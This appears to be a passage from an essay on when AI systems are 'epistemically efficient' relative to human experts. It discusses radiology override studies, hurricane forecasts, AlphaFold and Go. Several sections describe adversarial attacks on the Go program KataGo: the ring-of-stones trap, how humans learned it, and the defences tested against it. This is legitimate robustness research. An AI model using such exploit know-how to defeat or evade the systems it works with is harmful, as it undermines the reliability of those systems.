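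Shah and colleagues tested this on all 25 combinations of five radiologists and five chest conditions. When a false alarm and a miss were equally bad, the cases where the radiologist's opinion added more information also tended to be those where it improved the decision, in all 25 combinations. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, the opinion improved the decision at all in only seven combinations. Even among the cases where the radiologist disagreed most strongly with the model, the opinion had no estimated benefit in 97%.

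So a hospital could correctly decide that reviewing an AI's answers is a waste of time even though the AI is not epistemically efficient. People might be able to predict some of the AI's errors, but reviewing its answers helps only if those predictions would change a patient's treatment.

### Chess and Go

Games are a harder test of efficiency than medicine, because the best programs are far stronger than any human. The relevant property in a game is what Arbital calls instrumental efficiency. A program is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its choices always serve its goal at least as well as any alternative you can think of.

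In his entry, Yudkowsky advises an ordinary player to treat a modern chess program as efficient in this sense. If the program makes a move that looks like a blunder, the player should conclude that they have missed something. He allows that a grandmaster with hours to think might find a real mistake, and says chess programs are not yet so strong that every apparent mistake must be a good move.

Go programs had a weakness that even amateurs could understand. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Human amateurs could beat the new program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

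The attacking program leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The weakness is also a failure of epistemic efficiency, because that estimate is a prediction and anyone who recognises the trap can tell that it is far too high.

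One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacking program's games and learned its method. Without a computer's help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. Three years of failure by skilled players therefore did not prove that KataGo was efficient. Finding the flaw took a computer search that used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training.

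### Attempts to fix the Go programs

KataGo's developer began adding examples of the trap to its training in December 2022, and the program soon learned to beat the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attacks against each. The table shows how often the new attacks won when the defending program used a very large amount of computation on each move.

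| Defence | New attack's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the trap (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever-newer attacks | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

All of these attacks were variations on the ring. Human players see only minor differences between them and find them all about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one version often failed against the next.

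The defences did make attacks harder. One new attack won 81% of its games against the program that had gone through nine rounds of training, but only 4% when that program had eight times as much computation per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack took little computation compared with finding a new one. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the vulnerability.

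Human players still seem to exploit the weakness. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智* (2026) reports that the former world champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can beat the strongest programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go. This was a casual remark rather than a test, but it fits the earlier results.

Ordinary good play is much less effective. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, but with a head start of two stones in each game. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) gives his lead at the start of the deciding game as 18.5 points. He won by 11.5, so KataGo gained about seven points on him during play. He also had five hours for the game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

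Shin Jin-seo had lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move by KataGo, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that the best humans avoid fighting the AI because, when it starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones undefended, they can be almost sure that it has an answer ready. They treat KataGo much as Yudkowsky advises ordinary chess players to treat a chess program. That is usually wise, but the ring trap works because KataGo sometimes leaves a group undefended and has no answer.

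### Efficient relative to whom?

Knowing about a specific weakness can matter more than general skill. The world's best player would almost never beat KataGo in an ordinary game of Go, but a much weaker player who knows how to trap it can. An AI can also lose its efficiency relative to people without changing, because they have learned something new about it.

The same AI may be efficient relative to one doctor but not relative to the hospital that employs her. A single radiologist sees too few confirmed outcomes to learn which of her disagreements with the AI are worth acting on. A hospital with thousands of her readings can estimate how much weight to give her opinion or discover a pattern like the one with implants. In the chest X-ray experiment, for example, seeing the AI's predictions did not help the radiologists on average. But the AI was still not efficient relative to someone who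 had its readings, the radiologists' readings and the data to combine them.

If a hospital has all the information its doctors have and can use it at least as well, an AI that is efficient relative to the hospital is also efficient relative to each doctor. But an AI could be efficient relative to each doctor without being efficient relative to the hospital.

It is hardest for an AI to be efficient relative to people who can build a correction for it. The European centre's developers removed most of the error in their AI model's hurricane wind speeds using only the model's own forecasts. More generally, a new version that is more accurate than the old one can predict some of the old version's errors. If we put the new version in the expert's place in the formula, w* must be above one half. So an AI that its makers can still improve is not efficient relative to whoever has the improved version,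 even if no doctor or forecaster can correct it.

Whether an AI is efficient relative to an expert also depends on what information each has. If a doctor has a patient's earlier X-rays and the AI doesn't, the AI can be efficient relative to that doctor only if the X-rays wouldn't improve its prediction.

### The case for efficiency

Failed overrides are still some evidence that the AI is efficient, because overriding an efficient AI can improve its predictions only by luck. The evidence is weaker the more often overrides would also fail with an AI that is not efficient.

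Suppose that one in ten AI systems in some field is efficient relative to the experts. Overrides never help with these systems, and they also fail to help with 70% of the others. Failed overrides therefore raise the probability that a system is efficient only from 10% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.63), or about 14%. Now suppose that researchers also try blends, look for useful groups of overrides and test what they find on new cases. If this search would find nothing for only 20% of inefficient systems, then finding nothing raises the probability from 10% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.18), or about 36%.

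Failed overrides are even stronger evidence if skilled people know the system well, have good reasons to beat it and learn quickly whether they succeeded. Hurricane forecasters nearly meet these conditions. After they had used DeepMind's model for a year, their track forecasts were still less accurate than its average track. But they also wanted their forecasts to stay steady between updates, and no published test shows whether blending a little of their track into the model's would make it more accurate.

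Of the eight cases, the CASP contest gives the best evidence, because its groups were competing to be the most accurate. In 2024 no group matched AlphaFold 3 overall on small molecules bound to proteins, or beat AlphaFold 2's confidence scores at picking out the best structures. On these tasks, AlphaFold may have been efficient, or nearly so, relative to the people who entered, though the viral tail fibre was a clear exception.

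Yudkowsky's comparison with share prices helps explain why such evidence is scarce in medicine. Traders who can predict a price's errors make money by correcting them, so easy corrections disappear. Large companies are under no such pressure, according to the Arbital entry. A company's share price often jumps when it drops a policy that many investors had long thought was a mistake. Those investors had no way to profit by fixing the policy themselves.

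Medical AI is more like the company than the share price. A radiologist who notices that the software raises too many false alarms on a new type of X-ray machine can complain, but usually cannot fix the software or profit from fixing it. Predictable errors could therefore last for years, so the fact that nobody has corrected them is weak evidence that they don't exist.

Someone with no record of successful overrides and no specific reason to doubt the AI should still accept its answer. For that person, treating the AI as efficient is a sensible working assumption, as it is for an ordinary chess player facing a strong program. A known fault or a decisive new fact justifies dropping the assumption for the cases it affects.

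### How much depends on efficiency

A commenter on the Arbital entry argued that efficiency matters less than Yudkowsky suggests, and had seen very few arguments about superintelligent AI that depend on it. Being efficient relative to people roughly means being smarter than them in every way, but an AI that is smarter in only some ways could already be dangerous or economically valuable. The commenter thought efficiency marks a fundamental threshold only for how hard it is for humans to do anything useful.

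According to the reply, efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but it is still a basic idea, and an AI with enough intelligence would plausibly be efficient. The idea also gives a quick answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will make a mistake a human could easily spot. If we can think of the better choice, we should expect the AI to think of it too.

The Go results weaken one part of this defence, the claim that an AI must be efficient at chess to play it at a superhuman level. KataGo is superhuman at Go by any ordinary standard, yet it made an error that amateurs can learn to predict, so an AI can be superhuman in a field without being efficient in it.

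Another comment on the page offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The proof assumes that a superintelligence would not knowingly keep a bias, and that it would by definition be better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. It would therefore already have predicted and corrected any error that humans could predict. The proof depends almost entirely on the second assumption. KataGo was much better than humans at Go but worse than an informed amateur at predicting this error of its own. The proof applies only to an AI that is already better than people at finding its own faults, and the makers of a medical or weather AI would have to show that separately.

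The first reader's one exception, how hard it is for humans to be useful, is what matters for overrides. But a hospital seldom needs to know whether its AI is fully efficient. To stop doctors from replacing the AI's answers, it needs evidence that the best weight on their opinions is below one half. It needs much stronger evidence before it stops collecting those opinions altogether, because it has to show that they would add almost nothing, even in the kinds of case the doctors know best.
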